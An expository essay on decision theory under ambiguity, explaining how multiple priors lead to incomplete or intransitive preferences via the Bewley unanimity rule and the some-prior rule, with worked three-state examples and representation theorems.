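# Incomplete and intransitive preferences from multiple priors, and the procedures that complete them

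## Several probability distributions instead of one

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when the result of each option depends on facts they do not know. In the standard account, a person assigns a single probability to each relevant possibility and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. In a rival family of theories, the person can hold a set of probability distributions when the evidence is too poor, or the experts too divided, to single one out. Economists call these multiple priors, while philosophers and statisticians use the terms credal sets and imprecise probabilities for much the same idea.

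One option can be better than another under some distributions in the set and worse under others. A person who takes this disagreement seriously may leave some pairs of options unranked, or rank them intransitively, for example by preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. Much of the theory concerns ways of repairing such rankings and what is lost with each repair.

### Acts, mixtures and one prior

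A *state* is one way the world may turn out. An *act* gives an outcome in each state, and a *constant act* gives the same outcome in every state. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) use the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, where the states are sun and rain. Taking the umbrella is a constant act, because the person is encumbered in both states. Without it, the person is free in the sun and wet in the rain.

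A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is to the person. Suppose the utilities are 10 for free, 6 for encumbered and 0 for wet. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states. The expected utility of an act under a prior is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. Cailloux and Destercke put the probability of rain at 0.8, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6 and leaving it has 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, and the person takes the umbrella.

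Most of the work on prior sets uses a richer version of this setting, which Anscombe and Aumann published in 1963. There, the outcome in each state is a lottery, a gamble with known odds. Lotteries let a person mix acts. Mixing two acts half and half gives the person, in each state, an even chance of receiving either act's outcome. Utilities mix in the same proportion, so an act worth 4, 1 and 1 in three states, mixed half and half with an act worth 2 in all three, is worth 3, 1.5 and 1.5.

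Three requirements on rankings matter for everything that follows.

- *Completeness*: of any two acts, the person ranks at least one as at least as good as the other. Whoever compares going out with and without the umbrella must come down on one side or call it a tie.
- *Transitivity*: if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c. Someone who ranks tea at least level with coffee, and coffee at least level with cocoa, must rank tea at least level with cocoa.
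- *Independence*: mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportion, does not change how the person ranks them. If a bet on red is better than a bet on blue, then a coin toss between the bet on red and a free lunch is better than a coin toss between the bet on blue and the same lunch.

Ranking acts by expected utility under a single prior satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. Each act gets one number, any two numbers can be compared, and the order of numbers is transitive. Independence holds because expected utility is linear. Let V(f) be the expected utility of f. If f and g are each mixed with h, with weight α > 0 on the original act, the mixtures are worth αV(f) + (1 − α)V(h) and αV(g) + (1 − α)V(h). Their difference is α(V(f) − V(g)), which has the same sign as V(f) − V(g).

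*Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) sets out the converse. Suppose a ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, along with three weaker conditions: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, small changes in the mixing weights do not produce jumps, and the person is not indifferent between all acts. Then there is exactly one prior under which the person ranks acts by expected utility. So a person whose rankings reflect several priors, and who keeps the weaker conditions, must give up completeness, transitivity or independence.

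### Why anyone would hold a set

The best-known case for using several distributions comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which describes situations in which many reasonable people neither follow the standard axioms nor wish to. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Given a choice between betting on red and betting on blue for the same prize, many people bet on red. Given a choice between "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow", many of the same people choose "blue or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know (30 in 90 and 60 in 90).

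No single prior fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring a bet on red to one on blue requires r > b. Preferring a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, so b > r.

Gilboa and Marinacci trace the clash to independence. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bet on red and the bet on yellow gives an even chance of the prize if the marble is red or yellow, and nothing otherwise. Tossing the coin between the bet on "red or yellow" and no bet gives the same result. The same holds with blue in place of red. So if red is better than blue, independence makes the coin toss between red and yellow better than the one between blue and yellow. Removing the equal chance of no bet from the equivalent coin tosses then makes "red or yellow" better than "blue or yellow", again by independence. Many people who prefer red to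 blue have the opposite preference between these last two bets.

This may not be an error. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) give an example in its defence in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. A person knows nothing about the probabilities of two states and compares two acts, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1). Having no reason to favour either, the person is indifferent. If each act is then mixed half and half with the first, the first is still (1, 0), but the second becomes (½, ½), which is worth the same in both states. Independence requires the person to remain indifferent, yet preferring the safe act is defensible, because the mixing removed the uncertainty from the second act but not from the first.

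A set of priors describes the urn without false precision. Every prior in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 and yellow has the remainder. To explain the choices, the set must be combined with a decision rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an alternative explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think people approach the urn as they would an everyday bet, where whoever offers the bet probably has an edge. This lets them reproduce the choices with precise probabilities.

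Disagreement among experts is a reason to use a set of priors, whatever people's preferences about bets on urns. In May 2010, Gilboa and Marinacci entered the details of an imaginary couple, John and Lisa, into five online heart-disease calculators. Both are 70, both smoke, and their test results are identical. The calculators put John's ten-year risk at 25, 27, 25, 53 and 50 per cent, and Lisa's at 11, 21, 11, 27 and 27 per cent. The estimates differ because the researchers behind the calculators chose different variables, databases and statistical methods, and none of these choices is plainly wrong. If an insurance policy is worth its price to John only when his risk is above 40 per cent, it is worth buying on two of the estimates and not on the other three. Climate probabilities are harder to estimate, because there is only one globe, the record of earlier warmings is short and indirect,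 and present conditions differ from past ones.

John could average the five figures, but he would need weights for them, and he has none. Averaging can also lose a judgment that all the experts share. In an example from the encyclopedia, two experts both hold that events X and Y are independent. One gives each event probability 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. The average of their distributions gives each event probability 1/2, but it gives the two together 5/18 instead of 1/4, so X and Y become dependent, which neither expert believes. A set containing both distributions avoids this problem because X and Y are independent under each one.

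A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A person who must name one number gives heads probability 1/2 both for a coin that has landed heads about half the time in a hundred tosses and for a coin nobody has ever tossed. With sets of probabilities, the tested coin gets 1/2 and the untested one gets the whole interval from 0 to 1. Defenders of single priors correctly answer that their model does capture the difference in how the person would learn, since ten heads in a row should move the opinion about the untested coin much further. But this gives no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin now, and many people do prefer it. Some cases even lack the symmetry that suggests 1/2 for an untested coin. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and asks how probable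 it is that the next object will be toothpaste.

The usual reply to all this is that the axioms are compelling in themselves, so a person without probabilities should adopt some. Gilboa and Marinacci's response, which seems to me the central point, is that the axioms do not determine which ones. They argue that if there were good reasons for a particular prior, other people would share it. If there are none, the person is basing important decisions on an arbitrary number, and it would be more rational to admit to having no such reasons.

 

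### What the set stands for

So far the prior set has contained every distribution that the data, the expert reports or the known facts about the urn fail to rule out. On this evidence reading, the person's rankings come after the set. Much of economics uses a preference reading instead, in which an observer starts from the rankings and uses a theorem of the kind above to derive the set that reproduces them. Gilboa and colleagues warn that a set derived this way need not match any probabilities the person was given, or anything the person has in mind. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) still uses the preference reading, where the original prior set represents a decision maker's preferences over actions.

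An example from Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, shows why it matters whether the set of probabilities records only the evidence or comes from a person's choices. An urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. If the set records only the evidence, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 1. A person who judges bets by their worst expected utility then values a bet on black at zero, and prefers to bet on black from a second urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones. Critics have used this seemingly absurd preference against the rule. If the set instead comes from the person's choices and ranges from, say, 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case probability is 0.4, and the person no longer prefers the second urn.

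Hill then asks why the person uses the narrower set when the evidence allows the wider one. The person may believe something further about the urn, or may mind uncertainty less. If two people judge by the worst case and share the same utilities, being less averse to uncertainty than the other person amounts to having a set contained in theirs, so a difference in taste looks the same as a difference in belief. In climate policy, experts are supposed to supply the facts and the public or its representatives the values, and a set that mixes the two undermines that division of labour.

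The evidence reading also has a weakness, since Gilboa and colleagues concede that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, like the choice of a significance level in statistics. Still, the choice of reading affects how to judge every procedure for completing the preferences. If the set of priors represents evidence, someone who drops priors to reach a verdict ignores possibilities that the evidence left open, and needs to justify doing so. If the set merely summarises preferences, the only standard for a new ranking is whether it respects the old one.

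### Three acts and no agreement

In an example with three states, the prior set C contains every distribution that gives each state a probability of at least 0.1. C is a triangle with corners p1, p2 and p3. The act f is a bet on the first state, g is a constant act, and h does well unless the second state occurs.

| Act | Utility in states 1, 2, 3 | Expected utility under p1 = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Under p2 = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | Under p3 = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
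|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 4, 1, 1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| g | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h | 3, 0, 3 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

To compare two acts across C, one only needs to check its three corners. Every distribution in C is a weighted average of the corners, and an act's expected utility under that distribution is the same weighted average of its expected utilities at the corners. So an act that is at least as good as another at each corner is at least as good throughout C.

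No pair of acts passes the test, because the priors disagree about each one. Under p1, f beats g by 3.4 to 2, but under p2, g beats f by 2 to 1.3. Under p1, h beats g by 2.7 to 2, but under p2, g beats h by 2 to 0.6. Under p1, f beats h by 3.4 to 2.7, but under p3, h beats f by 2.7 to 1.3. In general, f is better than g exactly when the first state has a probability above one third, g is better than h exactly when the second state does, and h is better than f exactly when the third does. C also contains the prior that gives each state probability one third, and under that prior every act is worth 2.

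A person who ranks acts only when all the priors agree therefore finds f and g *incomparable*, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Under indifference, each is at least as good as the other. The usual way to distinguish the two is to improve one act slightly. If g rises from 2 to 2.1 in every state, a person who was indifferent now prefers g. A person who requires all the priors in C to agree still finds the acts incomparable, because f is still better under p1 and worse under p2.

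Which of the three requirements a person with a set of priors gives up depends on how they use the priors. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares two well-known rules. The first ranks one act at least as good as another when every prior supports that ranking, which keeps transitivity but loses completeness. The second requires the support of only one prior, which keeps completeness but loses transitivity.

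The second half arises because, as Gilboa and colleagues put it, the preferences a person can solidly justify are often incomplete, and decisions still have to be made. A *rationalisation procedure* turns an incomplete or intransitive ranking into one that is complete and transitive. If the original ranking only has gaps, the procedure may keep all its judgements and fill in the rest, which gives a *completion*. If the original ranking runs in a circle, with f strictly better than g, g than h, and h than f, no transitive ranking can keep all three judgements, so the procedure has to drop or weaken at least one. In either case the person adds something that the priors did not settle. For instance, judging the acts by their worst case puts g first with 2, f next with 1.3 and h last with 0.6, although the priors in C do not agree on any of these comparisons.

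## Asking whether all priors agree, or whether any does

Someone with a set of priors can compare two acts under each prior, but needs a rule for combining the comparisons into one ranking. The *unanimity rule* requires the support of every prior, while the *some-prior rule* requires the support of only one. Economists call the resulting rankings Bewley preferences and justifiable preferences, respectively.

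Write Eₚ(f) for the expected utility of f under a prior p. The rules are then:

- Unanimity rule: f is at least as good as g if and only if Eₚ(f) − Eₚ(g) ≥ 0 for every p in C.
- Some-prior rule: f is at least as good as g if and only if Eₚ(f) − Eₚ(g) ≥ 0 for some p in C.

The unanimity rule requires the smallest value of the difference over C to be zero or more, while the some-prior rule requires only the largest value to be zero or more. Both rules evaluate f and g under the same prior before comparing them. Judging acts by their worst case instead evaluates each act under its own least favourable prior. That method ranks g above f, but the unanimity rule does not, because the smallest value of Eₚ(g) − Eₚ(f) is −1.4, at p1.

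The table applies both rules to the running example. It adds g⁺, an improved version of g that is worth 2.1 in every state.

| Comparison | Difference under p1 | Under p2 | Under p3 | Unanimity rule | Some-prior rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f minus g | 1.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 | incomparable | indifferent |
| g minus h | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 | incomparable | indifferent |
| h minus f | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 | incomparable | indifferent |
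| f minus g⁺ | 1.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | incomparable | indifferent |
| g⁺ minus g | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | g⁺ better | g⁺ better |

We can think of p1, p2 and p3 as the opinions of three advisers. Any one adviser can stop f from counting as at least as good as g under the unanimity rule, or from counting as worse than g under the some-prior rule. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) describe this as a veto in *Preferences with Multiple Forecasts*, and they apply both rules to choices between menus. In their example, a government offers job-seekers a menu of jobs. Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of different kinds of labour demand, but Alice expects to learn much more before having to pick a job. Each values a menu by the expected value of the best job on it once the news has arrived, so Alice sees more value in a menu of specialised jobs than Bob does. A government that follows the unanimity rule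 may therefore be unable to rank the menus, even though Alice and Bob hold the same prior.

### The axioms behind each rule

The unanimity rule is usually named after the economist Truman Bewley, who circulated a paper on it in 1986. The published version, *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), begins with a puzzle about betting. If two people have the same aims and information but choose differently, and each has a single prior, then their priors must differ and they should be willing to bet with each other. Yet people often disagree and, outside casinos and race tracks, rarely bet.

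Prior sets can explain why people with different opinions may not bet with each other. Two people who follow the unanimity rule bet on an event only when the lowest probability one of them gives it exceeds the highest probability the other gives it. Someone with the prior set C gives the first state probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8, and someone else may give it probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9. There is then no bet on that state that both prefer to not betting. The person with C would buy a ticket that pays 1 in the first state for less than 0.1 and sell it for more than 0.8. At prices in between, neither buying nor selling is better than doing nothing. Bewley calls these limits lower and upper probabilities. They determine the whole ranking when there are two states, but may not when there are more, because different prior sets can then have the same limits.

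Bewley's first theorem treats strict preference as the basic relation and imposes six conditions on it.

- Which of two acts is better, given that some event has happened, depends only on what the acts yield within that event.
- An act that yields at least as much in every state, and more in some state, is better.
- Strict preference is transitive, and no act is better than itself.
- If one act is better than another, so is any act close enough to it.
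- Independence holds.
- The person respects known probabilities, so that a ticket paying 1 with a known probability of 0.3 is equivalent to a sure 0.3.

Given these conditions, there is a closed and convex set of priors (one that includes its boundary and every average of its members) such that one act is better than another exactly when its expected utility is higher under every prior in the set. The priors agree on events with known probabilities, and each gives every state a positive probability. C is such a set, since it is a triangle that includes its edges and every prior in it gives each state at least 0.1. The ranking is complete only when the set contains a single prior.

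A second theorem starts from lotteries over outcomes and derives the utilities as well. Bewley assumes that the person can rank any two lotteries once the state is known, and ranks them the same way whatever the state, so gaps in the ranking come only from ignorance of the state, not from unsettled tastes. Bewley claims no originality for the mathematics, which goes back to work by Robert Aumann in economics and by several statisticians.

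Bewley drops completeness but keeps the other conditions, which he defends by appealing to repetition. If someone faces lotteries with known probabilities often enough, the average result approaches the expected value, so it would be foolish to violate the conditions there. No comparable argument supports completeness when the probabilities are unknown. Bewley adds that a rational person uses reason and the available information to serve their own interests. This standard applies only where the person has a preference, so it doesn't require completeness. Aumann had already written in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable of all the axioms, and hard to accept even as an ideal.

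Later work mostly states the rule with "at least as good as". Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, use this version to study a seller who knows each buyer's beliefs only as a set. The seller wants to offer contracts that leave buyers with as little of their gains as possible, while giving no buyer a reason to take a contract meant for someone else. They define a strict standard, under which the other contracts must be unattractive under every belief in the buyer's set, and a weaker one, which requires this under at least one belief.

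In *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2018), the conditions for this version are transitivity, independence, continuity, a preference for acts that are better in every state, some strict preference between constant acts, and completeness only among constant acts. These conditions determine the set of priors uniquely, and the utilities up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

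The some-prior rule comes from Lehrer and Teper's *Justifiable preferences* (2011), whose theorem keeps completeness and weakens transitivity. Nakamura and Yanagita, in their study of partially rational preferences, set out the large core of axioms that this rule shares with the unanimity rule. Under both rules, the person strictly prefers some act to another, counts every act as at least as good as itself, can compare all constant acts, and satisfies continuity and independence. The core requires transitivity only when one of the two steps is obvious, meaning that one act does at least as well as the other in every state. Adding full transitivity to this core gives the unanimity rule. Adding completeness, and transitivity for strict preference alone, gives the some-prior rule. The geometry of utility differences explains why, but it is easier to follow after seeing what strict preference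 means under each rule.

### Strict preference under the two rules

Under the some-prior rule, f is strictly better than g when f is at least as good as g and g is not at least as good as f. The second condition holds when no prior in C gives g an expected utility at least as high as f's, which means f has the higher expected utility under every prior. Strict preference therefore holds exactly when the priors are unanimous, although weak preference needs the support of only one. This strict preference is the same relation as the one in Bewley's theorem.

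The two rules therefore share the same firm judgements. When the priors disagree, the unanimity rule leaves the two options unranked, while the some-prior rule treats them as tied.

The match is exact only when "better" means higher under every prior. The act k = (6, 1, 6) has expected utilities of 5.5, 2 and 5.5 under p1, p2 and p3, so it does better than g under p1 and p3 and equally well under p2. In the "at least as good as" version of the unanimity rule, k is strictly better than g, because k is at least as good as g and g is not at least as good as k. Bewley's original version does not rank k above g, because they tie under p2. Under the some-prior rule, that tie makes g at least as good as k, so the two acts are indifferent.

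It also follows that the some-prior rule never produces a strict cycle. Suppose a were strictly better than b, b than c, and c than a. Then under any single prior in C, the expected utility of a would exceed that of b, which would exceed that of c, which would exceed that of a, which is impossible. The same argument rules out longer strict cycles. The rule does produce cycles that contain both ties and at least one strict preference, such as the one formed by g⁺, g and f. Strict cycles require rules that combine "all" and "some".

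### Why several priors cost a requirement

Completeness, transitivity and independence together allow only one prior, and the reason is geometric. We can write each act as a list of utilities, one for each state, assuming for simplicity that utilities can be any real number.

Independence makes the ranking depend only on differences between acts. Let −g be the act whose utilities are those of g with the signs reversed. Mixing f and g half and half with −g gives ½(f − g) and 0. Since mixing must not change the ranking, f is at least as good as g exactly when ½(f − g) is at least as good as 0. Mixing with 0 shows in the same way that the factor ½ can be dropped. The ranking is therefore determined by the set K of differences that the person finds at least as good as 0. If K contains a difference, it also contains every positive multiple of it, so K is a *cone*, a set made up of rays from the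 origin.

In the example, f − g is (2, −1, −1), g − h is (−1, 2, −1) and h − f is (−1, −1, 2). The acts (102, 99, 99) and (100, 100, 100) also differ by (2, −1, −1), so independence requires the person to rank them the same way as f and g.

Transitivity makes K convex. If a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then K contains a − b and b − c. By transitivity, K also contains their sum, a − c. So K contains the sum of any two of its members. Because it also contains their positive multiples, it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

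Completeness requires K to be large enough that K and its mirror image through the origin together cover the whole space. Comparing f with g gives a difference d, and comparing g with f gives −d, so a person who can always rank two acts must have d or −d in K for every d.

Now suppose that K has both properties. K is not the whole space, since the person would then be indifferent between all acts, and by continuity it includes its own boundary. A convex cone of this kind lies on one side of some flat surface through the origin, so there are weights w1, w2 and w3, not all zero, for which w1d1 + w2d2 + w3d3 is zero or more for every difference d in K. If a difference has a weighted sum above zero, its mirror image has a weighted sum below zero and is outside K, so by completeness the difference itself is in K. K therefore contains everything on the positive side of the surface and, because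 it includes its boundary, the surface too, which makes it exactly a half-space.

An act that does at least as well in every state is at least as good, so none of the weights can be negative. Dividing them by their sum turns them into probabilities, so the person ranks acts by expected utility under one prior.

Each prior defines the half-space of differences whose expected utility under that prior is at least zero. For the unanimity rule, K is the intersection of the half-spaces for all priors in C. This intersection is convex, so the rule is transitive. But with two or more priors, some differences lie outside both K and its mirror image, so the rule leaves some pairs unranked. For the some-prior rule, K is the union of the half-spaces. The union contains a half-space, so the rule ranks every pair, but with two or more priors the union is not convex, so the rule is not transitive.

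For the prior set C, the overlap is a three-sided cone with edges through (9, −1, −1), (−1, 9, −1) and (−1, −1, 9). A change that loses 1 in each of two states must therefore gain at least 9 in the third to be acceptable under every prior. Moving from g to f loses 1 in each of the last two states but gains only 2 in the first. For f to be at least as good as g under the unanimity rule, it would have to yield 11 in the first state instead of 4.

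Bewley draws the case of two states on a plane, with the utility in each state along one axis. Suppose the probability of state 1 lies between ¼ and ½. Two lines with slopes −⅓ and −1 then pass through a given act, and each contains the acts that are equally good under one of the extreme priors. Acts above both lines are better than the given act, and acts below both are worse. Acts in the two wedges between the lines are incomparable with it under the unanimity rule and tied with it under the some-prior rule. The wedges narrow as the range of probabilities narrows, and with a single prior the two lines become one ordinary indifference line.

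The representation theorems follow from the same geometry. The proof for the unanimity rule uses the fact that a closed convex cone is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it, and Bewley's proof uses an equivalent fact for open cones. For the some-prior rule, let P be the set of differences that are strictly preferred to zero. Completeness means that P contains d exactly when K does not contain −d. If strict preference is transitive, P is convex and consists of the differences with positive expected utility under every prior in some set. K then contains d exactly when −d lies outside P, which means that d has an expected utility of zero or more under at least one of those priors.

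The same approach applies when the disagreement is about utilities instead of probabilities. In *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022), the odds are known and the conflict is between several utility functions, as when a car buyer cares about price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. Without completeness, one lottery is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in a family, and the argument again relies on closed convex cones. The theorems of Bewley and of Lehrer and Teper confine the disagreement to priors by assuming that the person can rank all constant acts.

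### The sweetening test

Under the unanimity rule, f is incomparable with both g and the improved act g⁺, which does not violate transitivity. Transitivity applies only where one act is at least as good as another, and the rule does not rank f against either g or g⁺.

The improvement would have to be much larger to make the two acts comparable. A constant act is at least as good as f under every prior only if it is worth at least 3.4, the expected utility of f under p1. And f is at least as good as a constant act under every prior only if that act is worth 1.3 or less. Any constant act worth more than 1.3 and less than 3.4 is incomparable with f. Someone with a single prior would find exactly one constant act as good as f.

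Under the some-prior rule, indifference among the same three acts is intransitive. The act f ties with both g and g⁺, because it is better than each under p1 and worse under p2, but g⁺ is strictly better than g. The cone K contains g − f, which is (−2, 1, 1), because its expected utility is 0.7 under p2. K also contains f − g⁺, which is (1.9, −1.1, −1.1), because its expected utility is 1.3 under p1. Their sum, (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1), is a loss in every state, so K does not contain it.

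Someone can use p1 to justify trading g⁺ for f, and then use p2 to justify trading f for g. No prior in C supports the two trades together, since they amount to a certain loss of 0.1. A person who accepts any trade that the some-prior rule permits can therefore end up worse off for sure. The unanimity rule has a similar problem if the person treats incomparable acts as freely exchangeable. Bewley deals with this by separately assuming inertia, under which people keep to their current plan unless the alternative is better.

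A more familiar source of intransitive indifference is the failure to notice small differences. *The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2014) recounts Duncan Luce's example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If a row of cups runs from one cube to five, a grain at a time, this person can't tell neighbouring cups apart and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last. In Luce's model, one option is at least as good as another when its utility is no more than a fixed threshold below the other's.

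Under the some-prior rule, f and g tie because the priors can disagree about which is better, not because the difference between them is small. If g⁺ is worth more than g in every state, it is strictly better than g, however small the improvement, whereas g ties with f until it has gained more than 1.4. Being able to perceive smaller differences would therefore not remove the tie between f and g, but better evidence about the states might.

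An observer cannot tell from a single choice whether someone is indifferent between f and g or unable to rank them. Someone who has to choose picks one, and then either accepts or refuses a small bribe to switch. Bewley thinks this is why economists often describe incompleteness as intransitive indifference.

### Judgement and choice in the same person

One person can have both rankings, since the unanimity rule describes what a person can judge and the some-prior rule describes what the person might do. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2020) develop this idea. A *mental preference* records the person's judgements about their own well-being and may have gaps. A *behavioural preference* records choices from pairs. Here, f is at least as good as g if the person can choose f when offered both, and strictly better if the person always chooses f. This ranking has no gaps, because the person has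 to choose something.

An example from the economist David Kreps shows why the behavioural preference need not be transitive. A consumer prefers 4 cans of beer and 11 bottles of wine to 3 cans and 10 bottles, but cannot compare either with 20 cans and 6 bottles. The consumer will never choose 3 and 10 when 4 and 11 is available, but may sometimes choose 3 and 10 over 20 and 6, and sometimes 20 and 6 over 4 and 11. These choices follow the same pattern as those among g, f and g⁺, with beer and wine in place of states.

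Two conditions link the rankings. *Possibility* requires that if f is not mentally at least as good as g, the person can choose g. *Strong Consistency* requires that if f is mentally better than g, and stays better after any small enough change to both acts, the person always chooses f.

The proviso about small changes matters for acts like k = (6, 1, 6), which is mentally better than g but only ties with it under p2. If k gave 0.99 instead of 1 in the second state, its expected utility under p2 would fall from 2 to 1.992, and the two acts would become incomparable. Without the proviso, the person would always have to choose k over g, but would be free to choose g after this change. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues find this instability implausible, since a choice made in all circumstances should survive a small error in describing the act.

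Their main theorem assumes that the mental preference satisfies the axioms of the unanimity rule, that the behavioural preference is continuous, and that the two conditions above hold. Under these assumptions, the same set of priors and the same utility function generate both rankings, the mental preference by the unanimity rule and the behavioural preference by the some-prior rule.

The theorem assumes very little about behaviour directly, and even completeness is a consequence. If f is not mentally at least as good as g, the person can choose g, by Possibility. If f is mentally at least as good as g, mixing a little of a good outcome into f and the same amount of a bad one into g makes the improved f robustly better than the worsened g, so the person always chooses the improved f. As the amounts shrink to zero, continuity implies that the person can choose f itself. The person can therefore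 choose at least one of the two in both cases, as completeness requires.

Conversely, an observer who sees only choices can work out the judgements behind them. The method is the *transitive core*, which Nishimura introduced to infer what is good for someone whose preferences are not transitive. In the transitive core, f is at least as good as g when, for every other act h, a person who can choose h over f can also choose h over g, and a person who can choose g over h can also choose f over h. Nishimura shows that this is the only method that satisfies six conditions, one of which is that a preference outside every cycle counts as evidence of welfare.

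The test correctly shows that the person has no judgement between f and g. The person can choose a constant act worth 1.9 over f, because f is worth only 1.3 under p2, but would never choose it over g. Therefore f is not mentally at least as good as g. The act (3.9, 0.9, 0.9), which is f with 0.1 removed in every state, is worth 3.3 under p1, so the person can choose it over g but would never choose it over f. So g is not mentally at least as good as f either.

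The test can fail when there is both a best and a worst possible outcome. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give a case with two states, utilities between −1 and 1, and a prior set that contains every distribution. One act is worth −1 in the first state and 1 in the second, and a rival is worth 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Under the prior certain of the second state, the first act has the best possible value, so it can be chosen over any other, and the rival has the worst, so any act can be chosen over it. The test therefore counts the first act as at least as good as its rival, though it is far worse under the prior certain of the first state. A different test, which mixes small amounts of other acts into the two being compared, recovers the mental preference without any condition on the outcomes.

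Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues had earlier paired the unanimity rule with the worst-case ranking, which makes choices transitive but violates independence, whereas choices in the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues satisfy independence but may be intransitive. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues compare the two models to games against Nature. The worst-case decision maker chooses as if Nature were hostile, while theirs chooses any option that is a best reply to some belief about a neutral Nature.

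The theorem also gives a foundation for robust ordinal regression, a technique decision analysts already use. An analyst asks a client for a few comparisons the client is sure of and keeps every parameter value consistent with the answers. Option f is *necessarily* preferred to g when it does at least as well under all the remaining values, and *possibly* preferred when it does at least as well under at least one. Suppose a client accepts, for each of the three states, that a ticket paying 1 in that state is at least as good as a sure 0.1. The priors consistent with these three answers are exactly the members of C. For this client, g⁺ is necessarily preferred to g, and f and g are each possibly preferred to the other.

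In this model, two people with the same mental preference have the same possible choices, because every prior in the set justifies a choice equally well. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues relax this by giving each prior p a penalty c(p), which is higher the less plausible the person finds p. The person can then choose f over g only if, for some prior, the expected utility of f exceeds that of g by at least the penalty. Suppose a person has the prior set C but doubts the priors that give the first state a high probability. The penalty is zero up to a probability of 0.2 and rises by 0.4 for each further 0.1. The advantage of f over g under a prior is three times the probability of the first state, minus 1. This is less than the penalty at every probability (at 0.8, for example, the advantage is 1.4 and the penalty is 2.4), so the person always chooses g. Someone with the same prior set and no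 such doubts would sometimes choose f. If outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, the transitive core still recovers the mental preference that the two share.

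## Rules between these two, and how strict cycles arise

A ranking needs every adviser's support under the unanimity rule, but only one adviser's support under the some-prior rule. Many groups use a rule in between, such as a majority vote. Some of these rules strictly rank f, g and h where the unanimity rule leaves them unranked and the some-prior rule leaves them tied, but the strict rankings can form a cycle.

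### Panels of advisers

Suppose that the advisers sit on panels, and that a is at least as good as b when all the members of at least one panel agree that it is. Lehrer and Teper introduced this model alongside the some-prior rule, and Nakamura and Yanagita call the resulting rankings *generalised Bewley preferences*. Each panel is a set of priors P, and the rule is:

- a is at least as good as b if and only if, for at least one panel P, Eₚ(a) − Eₚ(b) ≥ 0 for every p in P.

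A single panel containing every prior in C gives the unanimity rule, and a separate panel for each prior gives the some-prior rule. The panels may also stand for several selves in one person, who accepts a ranking as soon as any one self is sure of it. A ranking can be represented by panels in this way exactly when it satisfies the axioms that the unanimity and some-prior rules share, which include independence but not completeness or full transitivity.

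Such a ranking can therefore be both incomplete and intransitive. Suppose panel A holds the priors p1 and p2, and panel B holds (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), all of which belong to C. For each of the three states, consider a bet worth 1 in that state and 0 in the others. The members of each panel disagree about whether the first state is likelier than the second, so neither panel supports either of those two bets over the other, and the ranking leaves them unranked. Both members of panel B find the bet on the third state at least as good as a sure 0.6, while both members of panel A find a sure 0.1 at least as good as that bet. The person therefore ranks 0.1 at least as high as the bet, and the bet at least as high as 0.6.

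Nakamura and Yanagita rule this out with an axiom, *constant-bound transitivity*, which says that if a constant act x is at least as good as an act f, and f is at least as good as a constant act y, then x is at least as good as y. In their example of a violation, someone ranks a sure $100 at least as high as f, and f at least as high as a sure $200, but prefers $200 to $100. People know what constant acts are worth, so constant acts can serve as upper and lower limits on the value of an uncertain act, and the upper limit should not be worth less than the lower one. The axiom implies that two constant acts that both tie with f also tie with each other.

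The unanimity rule satisfies the axiom. The some-prior rule violates it, because f ties with every constant act from 1.3 to 3.4. The axiom covers only chains with a single uncertain act in the middle.

### Accepting either test, requiring both, or averaging

There are two natural ways to combine "all" and "some" when the advisers sit on panels. In the *unanimous-panel test*, which is the rule above, *a* passes against *b* if all members of at least one panel find *a* at least as good as *b*. In the *every-panel test*, *a* passes against *b* if each panel has at least one member who finds *a* at least as good as *b*.

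If a fails either test against b, then b passes the other test against a. For example, if a fails the unanimous-panel test, every panel has a member who strictly favours b, so b passes the every-panel test. Someone who accepts a ranking when it passes either test can therefore rank any two acts.

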